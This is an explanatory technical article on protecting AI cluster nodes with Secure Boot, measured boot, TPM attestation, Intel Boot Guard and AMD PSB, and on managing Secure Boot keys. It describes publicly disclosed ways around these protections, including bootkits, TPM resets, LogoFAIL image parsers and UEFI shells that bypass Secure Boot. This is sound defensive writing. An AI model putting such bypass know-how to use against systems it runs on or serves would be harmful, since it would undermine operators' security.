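# Secure boot, measured boot and TPM attestation of AI cluster nodes

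## How a server starts and what can be checked about it

Secure Boot, measured boot and remote attestation are ways to establish which software a computer ran during startup. A server runs a series of programs before its operating system takes over. Each program loads the next and can interfere with everything that runs after it. Secure Boot blocks programs that lack a trusted signature. Measured boot records what the server ran, and remote attestation lets another machine inspect that record.

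A node (one server in an AI cluster, normally with several GPUs) holds little worth stealing when it powers on. Minutes later it may hold model weights, training data and credentials for the storage system, so the cluster's operator wants to check the node before it receives them.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes frontier training sites as an unprecedented concentration of value, and names nation-states and insiders among the likely attackers. The obvious target is the model weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that a frontier model's weights represent hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, data and labour, and that a thief can easily use them. Their size helps the defender a little, because terabytes are hard to move out of a building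 unnoticed. But a credential such as a storage key fits in a few hundred bytes, and whoever copies one from a node may be able to fetch the weights from somewhere else.

### From power-on to the first job

Before a server's main processor starts, a smaller computer on the same board, the baseboard management controller (BMC), is already running. Administrators use it to manage the server remotely. According to Cloudflare, which runs a large server network, a BMC can monitor its host's hardware, cycle the power and update the firmware. The BMC has its own processor and software, so it is not part of the host's boot sequence, but it can still affect that sequence.

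When the main processor gets power, it runs startup code from a fixed address. That code initialises enough of the hardware to run the rest of the firmware, the software stored in a flash chip on the motherboard. Firmware on current servers generally follows UEFI, the standard for initialising a machine and starting its bootloader. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) divides the firmware's work into four phases. The security phase (SEC) sets up basic hardware, and the pre-initialisation phase (PEI) prepares Secure Boot's checks. In the driver phase (DXE), the firmware initialises storage, graphics and networking. In boot device selection (BDS), it picks a disk partition to start from. A node that boots over the network gets its bootloader from a server instead.

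A GPU server can run many drivers in the driver phase, because this is when the firmware runs option ROMs, which are firmware stored on add-in cards such as GPUs and network cards. NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation*, a manual page for its server-provisioning software NICo, goes through the boot log of a Dell machine whose firmware loaded 29 drivers before the operating system. Most appear in the log as a length, a load address and a device path, with no readable file name.

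The firmware then starts shim, a small bootloader signed by Microsoft that contains a Linux vendor's certificate. Shim uses the certificate to check GRUB, the main bootloader. GRUB loads the Linux kernel and an initial file system, a bundle of drivers and scripts that the kernel unpacks into memory and uses to find its real root disk. The kernel then loads the GPU driver, which loads firmware onto the GPU. Finally, the scheduler agent (slurmd on Slurm clusters, the kubelet on Kubernetes) starts, reports the node as ready and accepts jobs.

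The earlier one of these programs runs, the more an attacker usually gains by replacing it. Replaced UEFI firmware can patch the bootloader and kernel as it loads them, and it survives reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. A hostile option ROM is nearly as bad because it runs inside the firmware with the firmware's privileges. A replaced shim or GRUB can skip the check on the kernel and start a different one. A replaced kernel controls the host's memory and can hide its own files and processes from any tool that runs on top of it. Programs in the initial file system run as root before the real disk is unlocked, so a replaced one could copy the disk's passphrase.

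The GPU driver runs inside the kernel and handles the data going to and from the GPU. An answer to *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* on NVIDIA's developer forum explains that the GPU signs measurements of its own firmware, including the part the driver loads, but that NVIDIA's attestation does not check whether the kernel driver itself is genuine. The scheduler agent has the least power over the machine, but it handles the jobs, so an attacker who replaces it can read any secret that a job brings with it.

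Within one boot, each stage can control only the stages after it, but a later stage can change what the earlier ones run at the next boot. Someone with root access to the running system can overwrite the bootloader on disk, and sometimes the firmware in flash, and so control the early stages after a reboot. Malware that does this is called a bootkit. The NSA points out that it runs outside the user software environment that anti-malware tools monitor.

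### Refusing and recording

In verified boot, each program checks the signature on the next one and refuses to start it if the check fails. UEFI Secure Boot, the version found on servers, uses lists of allowed and forbidden keys and cryptographic hashes stored in the firmware. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. In measured boot, each program computes the hash of the next one, records it, and starts the next program regardless. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) describes the results as a chain of trust for verified boot and a chain of measurements for measured boot.

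When a program fails its signature check on a real server, Secure Boot blocks it but continues the boot if the machine can manage without it, whereas in their account a single failed signature halts the whole boot. The NSA gives the example of a blocked RAID controller, which does not prevent the server from starting from another disk. Some firmware also has a fast mode that may skip the check on unchanged drivers. The firmware's own enforcement ends at the bootloader, which must carry out the later checks itself.

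A signature check establishes who approved a file, so a kernel that continues these checks can reject good software if the machine does not trust the signing key. NVIDIA's installation notes for a preview of its Linux driver show this happening on a machine with Secure Boot enabled, where the kernel rejected NVIDIA's own module because the machine did not trust the key that signed it.

To see how the two methods differ, suppose someone alters a node's kernel so that it copies model weights to an outside address. The outcome depends on how the altered kernel got onto the node.

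| The kernel that runs, or tries to | Verified boot | Measured boot, with someone checking the record |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, with no valid signature | Refuses to start it | Starts it; the unfamiliar hash shows up in the record |
| Altered, then signed with a stolen but trusted key | Starts it | Starts it; the unfamiliar hash shows up |
| Genuine but old, with a hole the attacker can use | Starts it until someone revokes it | Starts it; the hash shows up as outdated if the checker keeps its list current |
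| Altered by the vendor's own build system, then approved by the operator | Starts it | Starts it; the hash matches the approved one |
| Genuine at boot, altered in memory afterwards | No further check | No new entry |

Verified boot does better in the first row because the hostile kernel never runs. Under measured boot it does run, and for a while it can use the network and whatever is on the local disk, so measured boot can protect only what the operator has not yet sent. Measured boot does better in the second and third rows because the checker can insist on one exact kernel, while Secure Boot accepts anything from an approved signer. Both methods fail in the last two rows.

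Measured boot is useful only if someone reads the record. The Dell log in NVIDIA's manual contains an entry showing that Secure Boot was off. The machine still booted, because measured boot is designed to record the startup without blocking it, so only a reader of the log would find out. Secure Boot, as the NSA notes, has no mechanism of its own for proving its state to an outside party. An administrator can query the setting from the running system, but a compromised kernel can return a false answer. The two methods complement each other, and the NSA warns administrators not to assume that a machine with TPM attestation or disk encryption also has Secure Boot switched on.

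### Why a later program cannot erase an earlier entry

A record kept in ordinary memory would be useless, since a hostile kernel could rewrite it. Measured boot therefore uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or firmware component that holds keys and records boot measurements. A TPM typically has 24 Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), each assigned to certain kinds of measurement. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend them, and TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of a widely used open-source UEFI implementation, gives the rule:

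`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)`

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the two bars mean that one value follows directly after the other, and the measurement is the hash of the program or setting.

Take a register that starts at zero, and let s, g and k be the hashes of shim, GRUB and the kernel. The firmware measures shim, giving P1 = H(0 || s). Shim measures GRUB, giving P2 = H(P1 || g). GRUB measures the kernel, giving P3 = H(P2 || k). The final value depends on all three hashes and on their order. (A real boot makes many more entries and spreads them over several registers, but the arithmetic in each is the same.)

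Suppose an attacker replaces GRUB with a version whose hash is g′. Shim measures this version before starting it, so the register holds H(P1 || g′) by the time the hostile code runs. To hide the change, the attacker would have to find a value x such that H(H(P1 || g′) || x) equals P3, which would take about 2^256 guesses with SHA-256. Resetting the register to zero would be easier, but the *PC Client Platform Firmware Profile* from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that specifies the TPM, forbids resetting the TPM without also resetting the host. After a host reset, measurement starts again from the first program.

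The hostile GRUB can still record k, the hash of the proper kernel, and then start a different kernel. But GRUB's own hash in the record will be wrong, and whoever reads the record should distrust every entry after the first bad one. This check is weaker against a genuine GRUB with an exploitable bug. The attacker takes control after GRUB has been measured, so GRUB's entry is correct, and later entries may be false with no bad entry before them.

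The other weak point is the start of the chain, because no earlier program exists to measure the first one. This first component is called a root of trust, and anyone reading the record has to rely on its maker's assurances about it. The Trusted Computing Group counts the initial measuring code as part of this root, along with the processor that runs it and the physical connections between them. It also trusts the TPM implicitly. But the TPM is a passive device that hashes the values software sends to it and does not observe the boot itself. If a program starts without being measured, the TPM will still compute its hashes correctly. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) makes this point about existing checks in general, noting that replaying a record shows that it is correct but not whether it is complete.

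### Who judges the record

A PCR value is a single hash, so a reader can learn almost nothing from it about the measurements that went into it. The server therefore keeps an event log, a list of the individual measurements, in ordinary memory outside the TPM. Anyone who controls the machine can edit the log, but the edited log will no longer reproduce the PCR values.

Remote attestation uses the log and the registers together. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of the general architecture, defines three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, which here is the GPU node. The verifier is the service that checks the evidence against a policy. The relying party is the system that acts on the result, such as a server that holds storage keys. In one of the RFC's use cases, which is close to a cluster's,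 a service releases a machine-learning model, or the key that decrypts it, only to a device that has passed the verifier's check.

The verifier begins by sending a random number. The node's TPM returns a quote, which consists of the PCR values and that random number, signed by a key that stays inside the TPM. D'Onghia and Lioy explain what the number is for. Without it, a compromised node could send an old quote from before the compromise. The node sends its event log along with the quote, and Lacko and Švenda set out what the verifier should then establish:

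1. A TPM from a trusted manufacturer signed the quote.
2. The entries in the log match the hashes of known components. These expected hashes are the reference values.
3. Replaying the log through the extend rule gives the PCR values in the quote.

In NICo, a new server boots a small image containing an agent called scout, which contacts the management service, uses the TPM to answer a challenge and submits the PCR values. If the values pass, scout receives the certificates it needs for all further communication. Otherwise it receives none and, according to NVIDIA, keeps requesting them once a minute for ten years.

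### Four attackers

An intruder with root on a running node may have come in through a malicious job or a stolen administrator account. (Stolen credentials are one of nine categories of attack on model weights in a 2024 RAND study, which Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* summarises.) Boot checks work well against the intruder's attempts to persist, because an altered bootloader or kernel fails its signature check or produces an unexpected hash at the next start. They do much less before that restart, because the PCRs still hold the measurements from the clean boot before the break-in, and the TPM will sign a valid quote of those values.

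The previous tenant of a rented server had legitimate root access to it. In 2019 the firmware security company Eclypsium tested on IBM's SoftLayer cloud whether a tenant's firmware changes could survive the server's return. According to Threatpost, the researchers rented a physical server, made a small, harmless change to the BMC firmware, returned the server, and rented it again from another account. The change was still there. The Register (2019) noted that Eclypsium sells products against this problem, though that hardly affects the result.

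An implant confined to the baseboard management controller (BMC) could pass attestation based on measured boot, including the attestation that NICo repeats whenever a tenant releases a machine. That check should expose a changed bootloader or UEFI driver, but the Trusted Computing Group treats a management controller as a separate platform from the host, and NVIDIA states that measured boot is unsuitable for monitoring firmware outside UEFI.

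An attacker in the supply chain may tamper with a server, or with the software meant for it, before it reaches the operator. Whether attestation detects this depends largely on where the reference values come from. NICo relies on trust on first use, which assumes that a machine is clean when it first arrives. The machine fails attestation until its first measurements are approved, either by an administrator or automatically if an administrator has configured the service to do so. The approved measurements then become the reference values for later boots. If a modified UEFI driver is already present on delivery, approval makes its measurement one of the reference values. The alternative is a list of expected measurements signed by the manufacturer, which can expose tampering between the factory and the data hall but not tampering that happened before the manufacturer drew up the list.

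The last attacker is anyone in the data hall who can open the server's case, such as a technician or contractor. The extend rule protects the record only as long as the TPM and the server reset together, and someone with physical access can prevent that. Lacko and Švenda cite attacks in which someone resets a separate TPM chip on its own and then feeds it fabricated measurements that hide the intrusion.

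## Making the processor verify the firmware

Secure Boot is part of the UEFI firmware, so anyone who can rewrite the flash chip holding that firmware can remove the check. Something earlier and harder to change has to inspect the firmware before it runs. Intel's mechanism for this is Boot Guard, and AMD's is Platform Secure Boot (PSB). Both begin with code that the chip maker controls, and both use fuses, which are bits in a chip that can be set once but never reset, to record whose firmware the server should accept.

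### Intel Boot Guard

On an Intel server, the first checks happen before any of the server maker's code runs. The online guide *Intel® Boot Guard* gives the order:

1. The processor's microcode (its built-in low-level code) copies the authenticated code module (ACM) from flash into protected memory inside the processor. The ACM is a small program that Intel writes and signs. The microcode checks its signature using a key hash stored in the processor, and shuts the machine down if the check fails.
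2. The ACM reads the fused key hash, which is the hash of the server maker's public key. The maker burned it into the chipset on the motherboard during manufacture.
3. The ACM checks the key manifest, a signed list of key hashes in flash. The key that signed the list must match the fused hash.
4. The ACM checks the boot policy manifest, which must carry a signature from a key on that list. This second manifest contains the expected hash of the initial boot block.
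5. The ACM hashes the initial boot block (IBB), the first part of the server maker's firmware. If the hash is right, the IBB takes over.

The ACM stops after checking the IBB because checking the whole firmware image would take too long. The IBB has to check the rest, and the server maker decides how it does so.

Boot Guard has a verified mode and a measured mode, and a server maker can turn on either or both. The steps above describe verified mode. After a mismatch, the server shuts down immediately, shuts down after a delay, or does nothing, depending on another fused setting. The check is of little use if the server is set to do nothing.

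In measured mode, the ACM records the IBB's hash in the TPM and does not halt on an error, according to *Boot Guard*, a page from the open-source firmware project Slim Bootloader. This mode improves the record because Intel's code, rather than the firmware itself, takes the first measurement. If the firmware measured itself, an altered version could report the hash of the genuine one. coreboot's *Intel Trusted Execution Technology* describes the same arrangement for a related Intel feature, in which the ACM writes the IBB's hash to PCR 0 before the processor reaches its normal starting point.

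All of this assumes that the ACM has no serious bugs. In a white paper on hardening these modules, Intel (2024) concedes that bug-free code is difficult to write and describes ways to make bugs harder to exploit, such as keeping a second copy of return addresses to detect a buffer overflow.

### AMD Platform Secure Boot

An AMD processor contains a much smaller Arm processor, the AMD Secure Processor. After a reset, only the Secure Processor runs, while the main cores wait. *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024), by the security consultancy IOActive, describes what happens next. The Secure Processor checks AMD's root key against a hash programmed into it, then uses that key to check the server maker's firmware signing key. It uses the maker's key to check the security and pre-initialisation phases of the UEFI firmware. If every check passes, it releases the main cores, which start running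 that firmware. As on Intel machines, the maker's own code must then check the driver phase.

Makers can get this last step wrong. IOActive examined a Lenovo ThinkPad P16s, one of the few machines in its tests with PSB switched on. PSB worked as AMD designed it, but the maker's code relied on a list of flash regions and their hashes that omitted a region containing drivers. The list was also outside the part of the flash that the security processor had verified, so an attacker could have edited it. IOActive put a malicious driver in the omitted region, and the laptop loaded it. Lenovo issued firmware updates for the flaw, CVE-2023-5078.

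### What to settle before buying

A machine that supports these features may not have them switched on. Almost none of the machines IOActive tested had PSB enabled, and the firmware of the vulnerable ones lacked some of the data PSB needs. Acer told IOActive that PSB was optional on its consumer products, and Huawei asked IOActive not to publish. These were laptops, so the result is weak evidence of the rate among servers. But on an unfused machine of any kind, an attacker who reached the fuses that enable PSB could use them to disable it permanently.

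Server makers differ in whether they lock processors to their firmware. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, found in 2018 that an AMD EPYC processor it had tried in a Dell server no longer worked in its other test machines, although the site could swap processors freely between Supermicro and Tyan systems. AMD told the site in 2020 that its processors leave the factory unlocked. The first time one runs in a motherboard with PSB enabled, the firmware sets the fuses, and the processor then works only in boards whose firmware uses the same signing key. HPE first told the site that it used PSB, then corrected itself, saying that it fuses its root of trust into its own BMC chip and leaves the processors unlocked. Since HPE's own staff got this wrong, buyers should probably ask for written confirmation of whether the exact model locks its processors.

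The lock causes problems when servers are broken up for parts. ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost* pointed out that a fused processor looks the same as an unfused one, so a second-hand buyer cannot tell which boards it will work in unless someone has kept a record. ServeTheHome expected this to increase electronic waste. Dell replied that moving processors to another maker's servers was a rather limited use case and that it preferred to err on the side of security. Dell is probably right for an operator that sells complete servers or scraps them. Intel machines with a separate chipset mostly avoid the problem because the fused hash stays with the motherboard when the processor moves.

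Repairs are more of a nuisance in a large cluster. Lenovo's *Processor and heat sink replacement* tells technicians to check the fuse policy before changing a processor and requires the new one to have the same fuse status as the original server. Lenovo's *System board replacement* sets the same rule for a new motherboard. A spare from another maker's server may therefore not start, and an operator with several makers' AMD machines needs a separate stock of spares for each maker. Lenovo's *Processor and heat sink replacement (trained technician only)* also mentions "unfusing" a processor through the UEFI setup menu. This seems to conflict with AMD's description of the fuses as one-time programmable, so an operator would need to ask Lenovo what the option does before relying on it.

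The other decision is who holds the signing key. Usually the server maker does, and then only the maker can issue firmware that the machine will accept. An operator that wants to build its own firmware needs boards with unset fuses, or a maker willing to fuse the operator's key. Suitable firmware exists for some recent boards. 3mdeb's *Gigabyte MZ33-AR1 Dasharo v0.9.0 Released* (2026) announced an open-source replacement, with Secure Boot and measured boot, for a Gigabyte board based on AMD's Turin generation of server processors. For Intel boards, Żygowski's instructions for the open-source firmware coreboot list what the person setting up Boot Guard must supply, including the hash of the root key and the key that signs the boot policy. An operator that holds the signing key doesn't depend on the maker's release schedule, but must guard the key for as long as the servers run.

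If the private key behind a fused hash leaks, an attacker can sign firmware that the server will accept for the rest of its life, because the maker cannot replace the hash in the fuses. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, found firmware released in 2025 that still depended on Boot Guard keys, years after the main leaks of those keys. A leak of the lower key, which signs the boot policy manifest, is less serious because the maker can ship a new key manifest that leaves it out. The server must also refuse the old manifest, or an attacker can put it back. AMD's fuses include a field for revoking firmware signing keys by revision number, so makers that have planned for it can revoke a leaked key.

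The same permanence affects the choice of signature algorithm. Intel's code modules accept manifests signed with LMS, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and Intel lists this as supported on servers. Where the key's hash is in silicon and older software still has to work, Intel recommends signing with both LMS and a conventional algorithm. A buyer who expects to keep servers into the 2030s should ask which kind of key the maker has fused.

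### Checking that the feature is on

On Linux, an operator can start with fwupd, a widely used firmware update tool that also prints a security report. A sample report in 3mdeb's *The Dasharo Path to HSI-3* (2025) has separate lines for whether Boot Guard is enabled, whether its ACM is protected and whether its fuse setting is valid. On AMD machines, the kernel's `fused_part` file shows whether the processor is fused. A processor can be fused while PSB is off, and fwupd tests for each separately.

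Tools can misreport Boot Guard's status. In a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, 3mdeb (2025) explained that they read it from registers in Intel's Management Engine, a controller in the chipset, and that the layout of those registers varies by version. If someone has disabled the engine, a tool may report that Boot Guard is off when it is working. According to *Plugin: Intel ME*, fwupd can also recognise key manifests that use some of the leaked Boot Guard keys. Operators should check for these on delivery, while they can still return the machine.

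All these answers pass through the running kernel, so a source outside the operating system helps. Lenovo servers write the PSB fuse status to the management controller's log. Lenovo's *FQXSFPU4073G* documents the warning for a server that should have fused processors but contains an unfused one, and another warning covers the reverse. Operators who collect these entries from every node would also catch a technician's mistake after a repair.

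### LogoFAIL: a picture that takes over signed firmware

Boot Guard and PSB verify that firmware came from its maker unaltered, but they don't protect against exploitable bugs in the maker's own code. In December 2023 the firmware security company Binarly published a large set of such bugs under the name LogoFAIL. UEFI firmware can display a logo during startup, so it contains parsers for image formats such as BMP, PNG and JPEG. These parsers run in the driver phase with the firmware's full privileges. Some makers let customers supply their own logo, either as a file on the EFI system partition (the disk partition that holds the bootloader) or in a variable stored by the firmware. A malformed image in either place can corrupt memory when the parser reads it and give an attacker control of the firmware.

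Binarly's *Finding LogoFAIL* (2023) describes finding the bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. The first crashes came within seconds, and some parsers crashed even on valid pictures from the internet. Binarly traced the crashes to 29 bugs and judged 15 of them exploitable. The code came from AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, which supply UEFI firmware to most server and PC makers, so the same bugs reached many brands.

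| Maker | Devices checked | With a vulnerable parser | Exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acer | 2,218 | 614 | 139 |
| Dell | 1,420 | 526 | 0 |
| Fujitsu | 549 | 347 | 0 |
| Gigabyte | 1,329 | 1,273 | 0 |
| HP | 3,312 | 940 | 0 |
| Intel | 132 | 72 | 51 |
| Lenovo | 1,707 | 421 | 241 |
| MSI | 614 | 612 | 0 |
| Samsung | 46 | 10 | 0 |
| Supermicro | 5,382 | 4,225 | 0 |

The last column depends on whether an attacker can get an image to the parser. Nearly four-fifths of the Supermicro devices had a vulnerable parser, but Binarly counted none as exploitable. Even where the column shows zero, someone with physical access and a flash programmer can replace the logo on any machine where Boot Guard does not cover it. Dell's machines resisted this attack too, because Dell kept the logo inside the region that Boot Guard protects and offered no way to customise it.

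On the exploitable machines, an attacker with administrator rights could change the logo from the running system. Boot Guard did not detect the change because the parser was the maker's genuine code and the image lay outside the region it checks. Secure Boot did not detect it either because it checks programs, not images. Binarly demonstrated the attack on a machine with both features enabled. Measured boot may also miss it, since according to Binarly the integrity measurements happen before the image takes effect. A genuine but exploitable bootloader creates the same problem later in the boot.

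CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, tracks the bugs as CVE-2023-39539 for AMI, CVE-2023-40238 for Insyde and CVE-2023-5058 for Phoenix. Fixing them requires a firmware update from the server's maker with corrected parsers. The old firmware still has a valid signature, however, so an attacker may be able to reinstall it. AMD's rollback protection blocks this, but only the maker can turn it on. fwupd's *Host Security ID Specification* includes a test for the protection. Running nodes without a local disk stops an attacker from reaching the parser through the logo file, but not through the firmware variable. Matrosov and Pagani cite Bootkitty, a proof-of-concept bootkit that used LogoFAIL to get around Secure Boot.

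### UEFI shells left in flash

The UEFI shell is a command-line program that server makers include in firmware for diagnostics and support. It can read and change physical memory, which helps both service engineers and attackers. On 8 September 2026 CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#718077, *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash can be used to bypass Secure Boot*, after a report from Stas Lyakhov of Eclypsium.

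The shell in these cases is part of the signed firmware, so it passes the processor's check, and the firmware can then run it without checking for a Secure Boot signature. Many makers try to prevent this by removing the shell from the boot menu whenever Secure Boot is on. Lyakhov found that someone able to edit the boot entries could get around this. Gigabyte attributed the problem on its boards to a logic error in AMI's firmware, which failed to remove every entry pointing to the shell. Once the shell is running, an attacker can overwrite the values in memory that Secure Boot relies on and load unauthorised software before the operating system starts. Gigabyte says the attacker first needs root access, which an intruder on a running node may already have.

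CERT/CC listed AMI, Gigabyte, Insyde and Cisco as affected. Cisco's UCS servers have a variant with its own number, CVE-2026-20293. Insyde said most of its customers are safe because they leave the shell out of the trusted part of the firmware. Intel and Phoenix were not affected. The status of 16 of the 22 companies, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, was unknown on the day of publication, so their customers have to ask them whether their products are affected.

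The fix is again a firmware update, and Gigabyte's update removes all the matching entries. CERT/CC also advises organisations to monitor changes to boot entries, which should be practical in a cluster where every node of a given type has the same few entries. Adding the shell to Secure Boot's forbidden list would probably not help, because the firmware does not check the shell's signature. The list can help with a related problem that Binarly (2025) reported a year earlier, in which Secure Boot trusted 30 shells from seven makers, nearly all because the makers had signed them.

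The security processor that these checks depend on has also had flaws. In a May 2026 bulletin on its EPYC server processors, AMD (2026) disclosed CVE-2025-61972, a missing lock on certain registers that could let an attacker with administrator rights run code on the Secure Processor. AMD supplies the fix to server makers, and operators get it when the maker of their servers releases a BIOS update.

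## Choosing whose keys Secure Boot trusts

After the Boot Guard or PSB check, the firmware uses Secure Boot's stores of keys and hashes to decide which drivers and bootloaders to run. Server makers fill these stores at the factory. An operator can leave them unchanged, remove some of the trusted signers, or replace them all.

### PK, KEK, db and dbx

The UEFI Forum's *Secure Boot and Driver Signing*, a chapter of the UEFI standard, defines the main stores:

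| Store | What it holds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| PK (platform key) | One public key, from whoever controls the machine's Secure Boot settings | The holder of the PK's private key |
| KEK (key exchange keys) | Public keys of those allowed to update the lists, normally the server maker and Microsoft | The holder of the PK's private key |
| db (allowed list) | Certificates of trusted signers, and hashes of individual files | Anyone holding a private key that matches a KEK or the PK |
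| dbx (forbidden list) | Certificates and hashes to reject | The same as for db |

These restrictions begin when someone enrols a PK. Without one, the machine is in setup mode, and software can rewrite all four stores without a valid signature.

Before running a file, the firmware checks whether db contains the file's hash or a certificate that verifies one of its signatures. A match in dbx overrides a match in db. If a file has two signatures, one match in db is enough to allow it, but a dbx match on either signature blocks it. A file that matches nothing doesn't run unless the firmware approves it for another reason the standard allows, such as being stored in the system flash chip, as the UEFI shells described earlier were.

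### Why a Linux server depends on Microsoft

A server with factory settings usually has a Microsoft KEK and at least two kinds of Microsoft certificate in db. One kind covers Windows, and the other belongs to Microsoft's third-party certificate authority, which signs other companies' boot software, including Linux bootloaders and the option ROMs on graphics, network and storage cards. The NSA's *UEFI Secure Boot Customization* (2020) attributes Linux vendors' use of this authority to market share, since most machines ship without any Linux vendor's certificate. Card makers have a separate reason to use it, because Microsoft's *UEFI Validation Option ROM Guidance* makes signature validation of option ROMs a requirement for Windows hardware certification.

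Linux vendors release new kernels too often to send each one to Microsoft for signing. Instead, Microsoft signs the vendor's shim, which contains the vendor's certificate, and the vendor signs its own GRUB and kernels. A server that trusts the third-party authority therefore trusts every vendor with a signed shim and any kernel those vendors sign.

Microsoft relies on a group of open-source maintainers to vet shims. Bottomley (2025) pointed out in the mailing-list thread *Clavis LSM* that even Microsoft's own Linux distribution has to go through their process. A vendor publishes its shim, source code and build logs on GitHub and answers the *shim review* questionnaire. Reviewers rebuild the shim and compare hashes to confirm that the binary came from the published source. They also look at how the vendor protects its signing key and how it stops its older, vulnerable bootloaders from running.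 To verify the vendor's security contacts, they send each one an encrypted message of random words to post back. After approval, the vendor sends the shim to Microsoft for signing.

Since October 2025, Microsoft has also required an annual security audit from companies that submit boot software. Microsoft accepts the shim review in place of the audit unless the submission contains other code that the reviewers can't cover (Pratishtha, 2025, *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates*).

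A cluster operator probably couldn't get its own shim through this process, because applicants must explain why the whole world needs to be able to boot it. The *reviewer guidelines* say that vendors whose software doesn't need to run on nearly all machines can sign it themselves.

An owner who only wants shim to accept one more signer can add a Machine Owner Key (MOK). An administrator imports the certificate from Linux with `mokutil` and sets a one-time password. At the next boot, shim starts MokManager, and someone confirms the change by typing the password at the console. This prevents an intruder with root from quietly adding a key over the network, but it also requires a console session for every node, either by hand or scripted through the BMC. MOKs take effect only after shim has started, so they can approve a kernel, and on many distributions a GPU driver, but not an option ROM or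 shim itself.

### Three configurations for a cluster

| | Factory keys | Factory keys without the third-party authority | Operator's own PK, KEK and db |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside signers whose code can run | Microsoft, usually the server maker, card makers, and Linux vendors with a signed shim | Microsoft and usually the server maker, plus any card makers the operator adds back | Only those the operator adds |
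| What stops working | Nothing | The Linux vendor's shim, and many option ROMs | The same, plus Microsoft's and the server maker's updates to db and dbx |
| Who supplies revocations | Microsoft | Microsoft for its own signatures, the operator for the bootloader it signs | The operator |

With factory keys, Secure Boot accepts software from many signers. Someone who controls a node's BMC or the network-boot server can therefore start another vendor's Linux with Secure Boot still on and read any unencrypted local disk. Remote attestation would come too late to protect that disk.

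Removing the third-party authority closes this route. The NSA recommended this in 2020 as a defense against insiders who can plug in their own boot disk or hardware, but in its 2025 guidance it called the removal unusual because Linux needs the certificate for shim. An operator that removes it has to sign shim with its own key and add that key's certificate to db. The operator should probably remove the Windows certificate too, since a Linux cluster doesn't use Windows bootloaders. Microsoft and the server maker still hold KEKs, so either could restore a deleted certificate with a signed update. The operator therefore needs to recheck db after updates.

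Option ROMs are the harder problem. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2020) found that they failed to load on a machine that had custom keys but none of the manufacturers' keys. A GPU may still work under Linux, because its driver can initialise the card later. But a network card that the node boots from, or a controller for the boot disk, has to work before Linux starts, so it needs its option ROM unless the server's firmware includes a driver for it.

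The operator can keep such cards working by adding each option ROM's hash to db. The firmware will then accept only that exact version from that card, which suits a cluster of identical nodes. But when a card firmware update changes the option ROM, the hash changes too, so the operator must add the new hash before installing the update. The hashes can also be hard to get. In 2020 the NSA found that only some Dell servers could export them from the setup menu, and that some vendors treated them as proprietary. Dell EMC also offers remote tools for authorising individual cards.

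A newer alternative is Microsoft's separate certificate for option ROMs. The original third-party certificate, which expired in 2026, covered both option ROMs and bootloaders. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) explains that a system can now trust option ROMs without trusting third-party bootloaders. This works only for cards whose firmware has the new signature, and Microsoft began returning files signed under both the old and new certificates only in October 2025. Older cards need updated firmware from their makers or a hash of their existing firmware in db.

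With its own PK, KEK and db, the operator decides everything Secure Boot accepts. Even the server maker can no longer change the lists, although it still signs the firmware that reads them. But the operator has to track new vulnerabilities and sign its own dbx updates. Its dbx can be much shorter than Microsoft's, because most of Microsoft's entries block files that the operator's db would not allow anyway. If db includes the option ROM certificate, the operator still needs Microsoft's revocations for option ROMs. The operator could keep Microsoft's KEK to receive updates automatically, but Microsoft could then also add entries to db.

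The operator must also choose between one PK for the whole cluster and a different one for each node. The NSA considers unique keys more secure but slower to manage, since every KEK change then needs a separate signature for each machine. A shared PK seems reasonable for most clusters if its private key stays offline in a hardware security module (a device that signs data without releasing the key). A leak of that key would affect every node, so the operator should have a tested way to replace the PK.

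For an operator that already builds its own node images, the best compromise is probably to trust its own keys plus Microsoft's option ROM certificate. This blocks other vendors' Linux and avoids the need for a new hash with every card update. A small cluster running an unmodified distribution gains less from replacing the factory keys and may do better keeping them and spending the effort on attestation.

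### Enrolling the keys and recovering a node

The order of enrolment matters because adding the PK ends setup mode. The operator should try the procedure on one node of each model before the rest:

1. Save the factory PK, KEK, db and dbx.
2. Sign shim, GRUB and the kernel, and collect the option ROM hashes. Although the standard allows several signatures in a file, the NSA found that most firmware reads only one, so it advises removing Microsoft's signature before adding a new one.
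3. Clear the factory PK to enter setup mode.
4. Write db and dbx, then KEK, and the PK last.
5. Reboot, and check that Secure Boot is on and the stores contain only the intended entries.

Some firmware also has an audit mode, which clears the PK, runs every file and logs which ones would have passed. An operator can use it before step 4 to find a missing option ROM hash without risking a failed boot. If the firmware supports deployed mode, switching to it after enrolment prevents software from returning the machine to audit mode.

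While preparing its guidance, the NSA found that people often left an old certificate in db or the MOK list by accident. A node with that certificate boots normally but also accepts software it should reject, so the operator should test the new policy by confirming that the node won't boot another vendor's Linux. The NSA also advises turning off the compatibility mode for older operating systems, because some machines fall back to it when a Secure Boot check fails.

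If a node stops booting, the NSA advises trying these remedies in order: reboot, temporarily disable Secure Boot, restore the default Secure Boot keys, and reset the firmware. An administrator can usually do this through the BMC's remote console. But a blocked graphics option ROM may leave the screen blank, so it is worth checking beforehand that the BMC can restore keys without the setup menu. Disk encryption tied to the Secure Boot settings may also require its recovery key. The node should receive no credentials until the operator has re-enrolled the keys and switched Secure Boot back on.

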